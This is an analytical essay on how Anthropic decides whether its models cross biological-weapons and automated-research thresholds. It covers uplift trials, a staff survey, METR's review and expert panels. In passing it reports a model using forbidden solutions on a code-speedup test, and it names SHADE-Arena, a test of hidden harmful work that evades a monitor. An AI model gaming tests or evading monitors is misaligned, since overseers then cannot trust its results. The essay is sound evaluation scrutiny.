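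Anthropic later blurred the purpose of its limits by using the label "ASL-3 threshold" for both a ratio of 2.8 and a score of 0.8 on the virology tasks in a table in its February 2026 Risk Report. In 2025, it had used the ratio as the mark for ruling the ability out and the score as the mark for ruling it in. A reader of the table could conclude that Claude Opus 4 had fallen short of the threshold in the trial and wonder why it needed the stronger protections.

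### Ruling out as an equivalence test

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that a treatment does nothing and look for evidence against that assumption. A small trial that finds no clear difference leaves the assumption in place but does not show that the treatment is useless.

Researchers who want to show that an effect is small use an equivalence test. A company selling a generic drug, for example, must show that its product behaves almost exactly like the original. The regulator sets the largest difference it will tolerate and assumes the real difference is larger until the data show otherwise. The company succeeds only if the whole range of plausible values for the difference falls inside the limit.

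Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic is in the position of the drug company. It has to show that the model's help is small, and noisy data count against it. A good reason to put the burden on Anthropic is that if outsiders had to prove a model was dangerous, a company could get a reassuring result by running a poor trial with few participants.

The burden of proof can also be so heavy that almost no result would meet it. In a trial as small and variable as Anthropic's, the ratio would have to be about 1.5 or lower for the whole 95% range to fall below 2.8. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with ASL-2 protections, had a ratio of 1.53. Hardly any model that noticeably helped people with the plans would therefore have passed a strict equivalence test of this size.

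Anthropic held Claude Sonnet 4 to a less strict test. Under that test, a "cannot rule out" claim is fairly easy to refute when a model barely helps anyone. When a model's real effect is just under the limit, a decisive trial may cost so much that the claim can't be refuted in practice, even though it is clear what evidence would refute it.

### Better evidence from a laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a first attempt at a more realistic test. In 2024, eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that the model helped. However, both groups completed nearly everything successfully, which left little room for improvement, and eight people were too few to settle the question. The company said it was co-sponsoring a larger study whose results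 would be important to its risk assessment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models were the leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

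The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

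Both ranges end below 2.8. If Anthropic's limit is the right one for laboratory success, a result like this could overturn "we cannot tell". The upper ends of the ranges matter more than the lack of a significant difference, because a much smaller trial could also have found no significant difference without ruling out a large effect.

There is some reason to apply the limit to a laboratory trial, which is closer to what Anthropic wanted to know. The company considered planning on paper a much weaker stand-in for real attacks than hands-on work, and said it had used a similar limit for the planning trial to be cautious.

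But the ratios measure different things. Anthropic compared scores for plans, whereas Hong and colleagues compared how often people succeeded at tasks. Hong and colleagues also chose to combine the tasks after seeing how few people had completed them, which makes the narrower estimate less reliable than one they had planned. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials can overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Participants get equipment that an attacker might struggle to obtain, but an attacker might also be more determined and have more than eight weeks.

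Trial results can also be out of date by the time they appear. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.912 on the second virology task, up from 0.72 for Claude Opus 4. Even a perfect trial would have given Anthropic little evidence about whether the newer model needed ASL-3 protections.

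Anthropic's own trials have not filled this gap. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic said it automatically requires ASL-3 for any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. It runs the expensive planning trials only on weaker models, for which the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is still open. The uplift figure the report lists for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore comes from the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk any of these models posed.

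This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget if a capable model will get the protections regardless. It also means Anthropic doesn't collect the evidence most likely to show that such a model doesn't need them.

### The opposite complaint about novel weapons

The objection so far has been that Anthropic can apply a safety level too easily. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is too hard to apply. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, although it introduced protective measures for both.

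The writer argues that the two conclusions about CB-2 need very different amounts of evidence. To say that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need evidence that the model could help people through nearly the whole process of developing a new weapon. No company can ethically test whether people could design, make and release one. To say that the model has not crossed it, Anthropic need only point to one part of the process that is missing or uncertain. It can always call the model's good results on the other parts suggestive but insufficient. The writer thinks this pushes companies towards "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

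Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem. Its February Risk Report states that the model passed the higher of two marks on three of six computational biology tasks, and the lower mark on all six. On creative biology it scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic gave a test of analysing genetic data only to Claude Opus 4.5, and could not rule out that the model was at least as good as human experts.

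Other results were more reassuring. When PhD-level experts used a model to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, the protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the CB-2 ability. Specialists who questioned the model found it fast and knowledgeable but inconsistent at producing new ideas. Anthropic concluded that its models lacked the ability.

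Pointing to a missing step can be a good argument. If a weapon requires ten steps and a team can't do one of them, skill at the other nine won't be enough. But Anthropic has to show that the step is necessary and that the team couldn't do it without the model. A team with experienced biologists might be able to correct some of the model's mistakes.

Anthropic could not fully show either in February. It acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons. Without a good account of how such weapons are developed, it is hard to know whether a particular weakness in a model would stop anyone from making one.

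The writer's phrase "missing or uncertain" also covers two different situations. Evidence that a model can't do a necessary step supports the conclusion that it is below the threshold, while uncertainty about that step leaves the question open. Version 2.2 required stronger protections when the question was open. That rule was gone by mid-2026, so the same uncertainty could lead to a finding of "not crossed".

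Practical laboratory skill is the most familiar candidate for a missing step. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on this skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. In the laboratory trial, only 9 of 153 people completed the central tasks, which suggests that practical skill is still an obstacle for most beginners. The trial is weaker evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with trained scientists.

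The complaint applies less strongly to CB-1. Nobody can test that ability from start to finish either, but Anthropic has applied ASL-3 without waiting for such proof. When in doubt, the company has therefore applied protections for known weapons but judged the threshold for novel ones "not crossed". The protections it introduced anyway for Claude Mythos 5 reduce the practical harm, but the writer objects that no rule fixed in advance required them.

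### Warning levels fixed in advance

The post proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each warning level would concern a particular obstacle to developing a weapon, and a company would say beforehand which result would lead to which protection. The company would use measurements it can collect, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model or how often a human has to correct it. The post also suggests separating knowledge from practical execution, but leaves the exact levels to people with more expertise.

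Anthropic would then have to strengthen its protections, or explain why not, whenever the model made one difficult stage much easier, even if another stage remained too difficult. Outsiders could compare the published result with the published level. The company would still use judgement, but would have less room to choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

The laboratory trial shows how much difference this could make. AI gave no detectable benefit on the main measure, which was finishing the central tasks. But Hong and colleagues recorded 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI did better on 21 of them. That group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. A threshold based on the finished workflow would not have counted these differences,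 but a warning level for growing cells might have required a response.

The same data show the proposal's main risk, which is that with enough small measurements, some will cross a threshold by chance. If a company tracked 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. To avoid this, it would need to decide in advance how many thresholds a model must cross, or which matter most. It would also need trials large enough to measure each step, which brings back the problem of cost.

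Claude Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on Anthropic's virology tasks. That range was already something like an intermediate level, but Anthropic had not tied it to any particular protection.

Anthropic also has a reason to resist precise triggers, because warning levels could go out of date. This was one of its worries about the fixed tests it gave up in 2024. It could revise the levels before each round of testing and publish the changes, which would keep them current without letting it alter them after seeing the scores. This seems better than having no levels, though it would not show whether the chosen steps are the ones that matter.

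### Whether it is enough to check the inputs

A defender of Anthropic can accept that "we cannot tell" is hard to refute and still support the rule, because a rule for making decisions isn't true or false. If a city keeps a bridge closed until engineers show that it is safe, people want to be able to check the measurements and know what would get the bridge reopened. They don't ask for an experiment that would refute the policy. By this argument, a precautionary rule is acceptable as long as someone can check the factual claims it relies on and find out if they are wrong.

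The argument is right in principle. It relies on outsiders correcting Anthropic's evidence, and they can check some of it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, used Anthropic's published conditions for an RNA sequence design test to estimate that human participants had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, so the test might have understated what the model could do. The reviewers still agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2.

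The planning trial is much harder to check. Anthropic has not published the rubric that Deloitte used to grade the plans. Deloitte also updated it between rounds of testing, so outsiders can't tell how much the grading affected the scores. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but thought this could not explain every omission. Publishing the highest possible score, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon. They still largely agreed with Anthropic that it could not rule out ASL-3 abilities in Claude Opus 4. For automated research, METR found that the main input was once a staff survey, which outsiders can't repeat.

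Anthropic's limits are harder to check than its scores. The figures of 2.8 and 5 came from the company's own analysis of the threat, and it said in the system card that its best estimates of real-world effects relied on a probabilistic model. The card gives the limits but not the steps that produced them. No one can test such a model against past attacks, because there is no record of successful attacks with AI. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological abilities are harder to observe and measure than dangerous hacking abilities. An error in a limit could therefore go unnoticed for years.

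The step from the results to the decision is even harder to check. Anthropic said that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 and that 1.70 was not. It had set no margin in advance, so a ratio of 2.1 could have led to either decision. Someone who repeated the trial and got the same scores still couldn't say whether Anthropic had followed its rule correctly.

Anthropic has been more definite elsewhere. The February Risk Report includes a table of findings that would cast doubt on the company's conclusions about the risk that a model might sabotage the people using it. One is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can do harmful work without a monitor noticing. The chapter on known weapons lists developments that would weaken the case for the safeguards, such as new ways around the classifiers, but it doesn't list a result that would show a model doesn't need the safeguards.

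Anthropic could specify a test result that would show a designation to be wrong. For example, it might say that a model no longer counts as uncertain if a laboratory trial of a stated size puts the upper end of the 95% range below a stated ratio. An independent group could then run the trial to check the designation.

Anthropic would gain little from running that trial itself, because its capable models already have the protections and a single clear result would not make the next model safe. Customers whose legitimate biology questions the classifiers block have more reason to want an answer. For CB-2 the incentives are reversed, because a finding of "not crossed" leaves Anthropic free to choose its own precautions and a better trial could take that freedom away.

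## Ruling a threshold out by judgement when tests are saturated

The simplest way for Anthropic to show that a model is below a threshold is to find an easier task that the model can't do. By early 2026 its models could do most of the tasks it had prepared for this purpose. Such tests are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to show whether they are below the threshold. Anthropic could then either admit that it could not rule the threshold out, or rule it out on other grounds. In February 2026 it ruled out the threshold for automated research based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Later that year it ruled out the threshold for novel weapons based largely on the opinions of a few experts.

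### How much a pass reveals

A model that can do a junior researcher's whole job should be able to handle a few hours of well-defined research, so a model that fails the short task can't do the job. Passing doesn't show that a model can do the job, because it might be excellent at short tasks and still lose track of a project that lasts a week.

A pass is stronger evidence that a model has an ability when fewer models without the ability also pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and every model that has it passes the test. If only 10% of models without it pass, a pass raises the chance to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. If 90% of them pass, the chance rises only to 22%. In either case, a failure would lower it to zero.

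A pass on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. But Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself, so it needed some other way to show that the model was safe.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

The threshold was AI R&D-4, which concerns a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic published these results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task | The mark Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4.6 |
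|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 times with an experimental setup |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Building software that helps a weaker model do a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 at best, on two versions |
| Forecasting a series of measurements, hard version | An error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
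| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases and 65.8% of complex ones |
| Short research projects modelled on Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.612 |

Anthropic highlighted the 427-fold speedup, which it compared with a "300x threshold". That threshold came from a scale Anthropic used to convert speedups into human effort, while the pass mark was 100. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about one hour to make the code 4 times faster, 8 hours to make it 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

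The model's best result was equivalent to slightly less than a day of expert work with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), and to more than a week with the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance. This makes the threshold harder to rule out, because someone else could build a better scaffold after the release.

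The speedup is still a weak reason to think the model could replace a researcher, because it is the best of many attempts at one narrow task with a clear numerical goal. Anthropic also found that the model had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test of speeding up code, although it didn't think such problems changed the overall picture.

The model did fail two of the tasks in the table. One was the complex part of the compiler task, which Anthropic estimated would take a person about 40 hours, the same as for a 300-fold speedup on another task. The model was well past the mark for the speedup but well short of the one for the compiler. The other failure was on 45 difficult software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test developed by OpenAI, which Anthropic used to check for a lower threshold. The model solved an average of 21.24 of them, just under the mark of 22.5. The marks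 don't form a single scale on which a model has a definite position, so it is hard to say what passing most of them means.

Of the tests, the research projects most resembled an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic used a mark of 0.6, which the test's designer had chosen by judgement. The mark was set low enough for Anthropic to be confident that any model below it could not do that job, and Anthropic said a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

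Anthropic concluded that most of these tests could no longer help it rule the threshold out, and planned to stop using several of them.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic instead asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months, given improvements to its scaffolding and tools. An answer counted as a yes only if the respondent thought this was more likely than not.

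Asking staff has advantages over a fixed test. They know what the job involves, and they had used the model for actual work. Anthropic thought measuring effects on its own research might be more accurate than building another set of tasks. It had previously surveyed mainly the heaviest users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though Anthropic acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about it.

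Eleven respondents said the model was unlikely to replace a junior researcher within three months. Three said it was likely to, and two said it already could.

Anthropic contacted all five who had given the higher answers. It had reason to check, since several had also said things that were inconsistent with those answers. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

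Respondents' other comments help explain the result. They said the model struggled to manage a week of loosely defined work, revise its plans when it learned something new and keep track of large bodies of code, and that it lacked "taste", meaning a sense for simple solutions. But several thought it had enough raw ability for the job, and said that with some guidance it could sometimes finish a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day. Respondents estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%.

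Anthropic also had records of its staff using the model, which showed that it had failed at many research tasks a junior researcher would have found straightforward. This is a strong argument against full replacement, because a model that often fails at simple parts of a job can't do the whole job. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and saw fairly steady progress, but it had little confidence in that estimate.

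Anthropic said that the case for ruling the threshold out was weaker than for any earlier model, and described a "gray zone" with an unclear margin. It thought it very likely that near-future models could cross the threshold, and expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

Anthropic's Risk Report, which followed later in February, sounds more confident. Its summary describes the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in important fields. The two descriptions are compatible because the new policy had replaced the junior researcher standard with a much higher one, the work of large teams of top researchers. However, the new threshold also covered AI that dramatically speeds up such teams without replacing them, which the survey question did not cover.

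### How many dissenters it would take

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would stop it from ruling the threshold out. It said only that it would expect a model past the threshold to get many, from most or all parts of the company.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had set a rule that the threshold would stay ruled out if most respondents thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most estimated that it made them less than three times as productive. A critic of that model's assessment objected that a majority was far too weak a test, because if a quarter of the staff thought a model could do the job, there would be a substantial chance that it could. The critic still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of outside test results and the assumption that the new model was not a large step beyond the previous one.

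The objection applies more strongly to Claude Opus 4.6, since five of the 16 respondents, or 31%, initially gave one of the higher answers.

A defender of Anthropic could reply that the dissenters might all work in areas where the job is easier to automate. The threshold concerns the whole job of a researcher, so a model that can replace people in one area may still be below it. That reply is reasonable if Anthropic shows where the dissenters work and why their area is unusual, but Anthropic instead explained the five answers as misunderstandings or first thoughts.

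Even if everyone had said no from the start, 16 people are too few to show that hardly anyone disagrees. Fifteen of them eventually gave a clear no. If 18% of all technical staff would say yes, there is still a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) that 15 people picked at random would all say no, so a unanimous survey of that size can't rule out that nearly a fifth of the staff would disagree. If the five original answers had stood, the 95% range for the share saying yes would have been about 11% to 59%.

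These figures describe how staff opinion might divide, not the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The survey's answer options made it even less informative about that probability.

### What METR found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The lowest answer a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought there was a 1% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was a 45% chance.

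This was the survey's most serious fault as a way to rule out the threshold. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance that a model can replace a company's junior researchers is a good reason to treat the threshold as possibly crossed.

METR also thought several features of the survey could have encouraged reassuring answers. The title referred to ASL-4, and the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect to see them had to disagree with the heading.

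The follow-up conversations could have had a similar effect, since people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer to a colleague than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If one of the other 11 had misread the question and given too low an answer, the follow-ups would not have caught it. Checking only the higher-risk answers for mistakes tends to shift the overall result toward lower risk, even if every conversation is fair.

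One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR replied that Anthropic still could not say that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. In its original review, METR rated this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but recommended that people read the original.

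METR doubted that the respondents could judge such things accurately. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It was even more sceptical of people's predictions about what a model they had barely used could do with better scaffolding. Anthropic noted that the answers drew partly on experience with earlier versions of the model.

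METR raised two further objections to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for the automation of other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the risks Anthropic described could still arise.

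METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also been using the model for about three months by then, with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Unpublished material from Anthropic, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, though METR did not consider it sufficient. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

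METR was not fully independent, because this trial arrangement let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text, and METR hopes to avoid such general vetoes in future. Reviewers might be expected to criticise a company less when it can block publication, so METR's willingness to call the evidence inadequate is, if anything, more persuasive.

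### Why the grounds matter if the conclusion was right

Anthropic could fairly point out that METR reached the same conclusion, which is a good answer to the charge that releasing Claude Opus 4.6 was a mistake. But a company has ruled out a threshold only if it has evidence that the model is far enough below it, and a guess doesn't meet that standard even if it turns out to be correct.

The difference matters in practice because Anthropic had to decide before it released the model. Months of public use without a disaster could reassure METR in May, but that evidence did not exist in early February. If developers routinely depended on such evidence, they would be finding out whether a model was dangerous by releasing it.

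A correct guess also gives little assurance about the next model. The survey would probably have produced much the same headline result whether everyone thought the model had a 5% or a 40% chance of meeting the threshold. Anthropic expected a model to cross the threshold soon, so it needed a method that could distinguish these cases.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model counted as having crossed a threshold if the evidence was inadequate to rule that out. By METR's account of the survey, this rule arguably applied to Claude Opus 4.6. However, the February Risk Report, which METR was reviewing, came under version 3.0, and that version had dropped the rule.

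Anthropic had limited the harm a mistake could do. Claude Opus 4.6 already had the security that AI R&D-4 called for. The other requirement was the written case about harmful goals, which Anthropic had promised for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It published the case for Claude Opus 4.6 within days of the release. The survey therefore made little difference to the protections, but it determined what Anthropic told the public about the model.

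METR's proposed fixes to the survey would take little effort. Anthropic could let respondents give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "below 1%". It could also ask more people, use neutral wording and report how long each person had worked with the model. Alongside the survey, METR wanted figures that might show a change earlier, such as how efficient the company's algorithms were becoming and how much it was spending on research. The critic of the Opus 4.5 assessment had suggested adding tests that take a person a week or two. Models could fail these longer tests, though they would probably start passing them before long.

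The same critic suggested, as an alternative, that Anthropic say openly that these abilities had become too hard to measure well and that it was making its best guess. Readers would then know how little assurance they were getting. Anthropic came close to this when it described a "gray zone", but it still recorded the threshold as not crossed.

### Experts instead of tests for novel weapons

Anthropic faced a similar problem with biology. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, depends on whether a model can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. Automated tests can't measure that directly, and by February Anthropic's were largely saturated too, so it relied more on trials in which experts used the model or judged its work.

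In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours writing plans for new biological procedures. Anthropic found that participants who had the model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but the graders didn't generally consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as a warning only if the difference was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded.

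Setting a mark in advance doesn't remove judgement if the company can move it later. For the trial on reconstructing a difficult virus, Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 critical failures, out of 18, would be an important sign of growing ability. After consulting experts, it lowered the mark to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning written instructions into laboratory work. The change did not affect the finding on Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6, but a model that averaged three failures would have raised concern under the old mark and not under the new one.

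The evidence became harder to interpret with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small number of trusted partners in June 2026. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The result that pointed most strongly towards CB-2 came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three specialised in plant disease, and two of those were among the world's leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

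With only six teams, the generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the ranking is poor evidence that generalists do better. But it is consistent with the model having made specialist knowledge unnecessary, which is the ability CB-2 describes. The exercise had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the model closed a gap between the groups or whether the specialists had little advantage on this task to begin with.

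Some results pointed the other way. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, worked out scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack, and stress-testing found critical gaps in every one. Chemists who tested the model found that it was poor at exploring new ideas, made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. A novice might not notice such errors, but an experienced team might be able to correct them.

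Anthropic judged that the model was too weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. It also thought that such replacement "may now be possible in a few areas", and that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a new weapon. This judgement is much narrower than a claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It depends on how close the model comes to replacing a specialist rather than helping one, which only people who know the specialist's work can judge.

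### Fewer than ten experts

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had introduced with the public version of Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, summarises the experts' ratings. Most thought the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some considered it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, but none to a world-leading expert.

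The outside reviewers who had questioned the RNA design test were more concerned that these ratings relied on so few people. They accepted Anthropic's conclusion but estimated that the evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had consulted more than a dozen biology experts about Claude Opus 4.6, for which the decision was easier.

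The calculation used for the staff survey shows that a small panel can rule out little. If nine experts picked at random all say that a model is not world-class, as many as 28% of such experts might still disagree. With three experts, the figure is 63%. Such disagreement could matter a good deal, because specialists in different fields test different abilities and an attacker can choose the field where the model is strongest. But CB-2 requires the model to make up for missing expertise all the way from designing a weapon to spreading it, so excellent help in one field would not be enough.

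Experts can also notice things that wouldn't show up in a survey. After hours with the model, they can describe a particular mistake and explain why it would ruin an attempt. If three specialists independently find the same fatal flaw, that is stronger evidence than one would expect from such a small sample. However, outsiders need to know what the flaw was to assess that evidence, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish the details of a failed weapon design.

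The reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. Anthropic had given outside groups an almost finished version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as those from the model acting on its own. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had arranged the same for chemical and biological weapons, where it was less certain and relied more on opinion. They pointed to SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a model.

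The reviewers also wanted new automated tests. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced none for CB-2 since 28 May. Expert trials are slow, and the reviewers worried that these trials would become impractical as models improved faster and companies had less time for testing before release. A new automated test might saturate within a few months, but until then a model could fail it. The reviewers thought the existing process was good enough to support their agreement about Mythos 5.1 but probably too shallow for more powerful models.

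Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but had not, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

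## Acting without a finding, and rewriting the threshold

Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but still gave the public version extra biological safeguards. Its policy does not limit protections to models that have crossed a threshold. Anthropic can also meet a threshold's requirements before any model crosses it, rewrite the threshold, or give thresholds less influence over its decisions. It did all of these between November 2025 and the summer of 2026. None of them requires a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but they all change what a designation means in practice.

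### Meeting a requirement before it applies

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its leading models already had the security required by AI R&D-4, the junior-researcher threshold. Anthropic then promised to meet the other requirement, the written case about harmful goals, for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. It calls these documents sabotage risk reports. After that, finding that a new model had crossed AI R&D-4 would have added almost nothing to what Anthropic had to do.

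When a test is unreliable and the requirement is fairly easy to meet, there are good reasons to just meet it. A driver who can't tell whether the weather is bad enough for the law to demand winter tyres can fit them anyway. Anthropic also had some practice from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the risk from its models as of early summer 2025. METR and an internal team saw the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and commented on whether it should have removed them.

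Anthropic decides whether a new model "clearly" exceeds Opus 4.5, but outsiders can check this more easily than whether a model has reached AI R&D-4. They can run both models on the same tests, but they can't watch a model try to do a job inside Anthropic. They can also see whether the promised report appears and judge its reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again withheld some text from the public, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets, and planned to show it to some external reviewers.

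Outsiders lose information when the finding stops mattering. If a model could do the whole job of a junior AI researcher, governments and other companies would want to know, whatever protections Anthropic had in place. But once Anthropic has met the requirement, it has less reason to work out whether the model has crossed the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it may go into less detail on that question if its protections already keep the risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing".

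Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, made this arrangement a general rule. Once a model meets the new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic has to publish roughly what the sabotage reports contained. Anthropic considers this threshold similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 but believes several of its past models would meet it. In this case, rewriting the threshold made Anthropic more willing to say its models had crossed it.

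### Adding protections while denying the threshold

Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public. It has the usual ASL-3 classifiers against weapons work, plus new ones that restrict advanced biological research in general. When a new classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, the latest Claude Opus model answers instead and the user is told. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal by default. Vetted users with beneficial projects can apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities.

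These measures are close to what CB-2 would have required. The new classifiers already cover a wider range of uses, so the main remaining step is to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would also have been awkward for Anthropic, because in its Risk Reports it has to discuss which thresholds it has crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-2, that standard is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic would have had trouble claiming that it met this standard, since it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities. However, Anthropic isn't committed to meeting the standard,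 and it disclosed the weakness anyway.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as near the border of the threshold, and one of its earlier reasons for reassurance no longer applied. In one test, models had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus, of a type used in gene therapy, would assemble properly. Earlier Claude models did worse when also given potentially misleading training data, which Anthropic had taken as a sign of poor scientific judgement, but Mythos 5 stayed accurate. Anthropic gave such results less weight because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, a pattern Anthropic knows best from software engineering. It also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

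Anthropic alone decides when to add protections of this sort. In version 3.1 of the policy, the company made clearer that it can take steps the policy doesn't require, including pausing development, but no rule determines when it must take them. The LessWrong post that proposed intermediate warning levels objected to the Mythos 5 safeguards for this reason.

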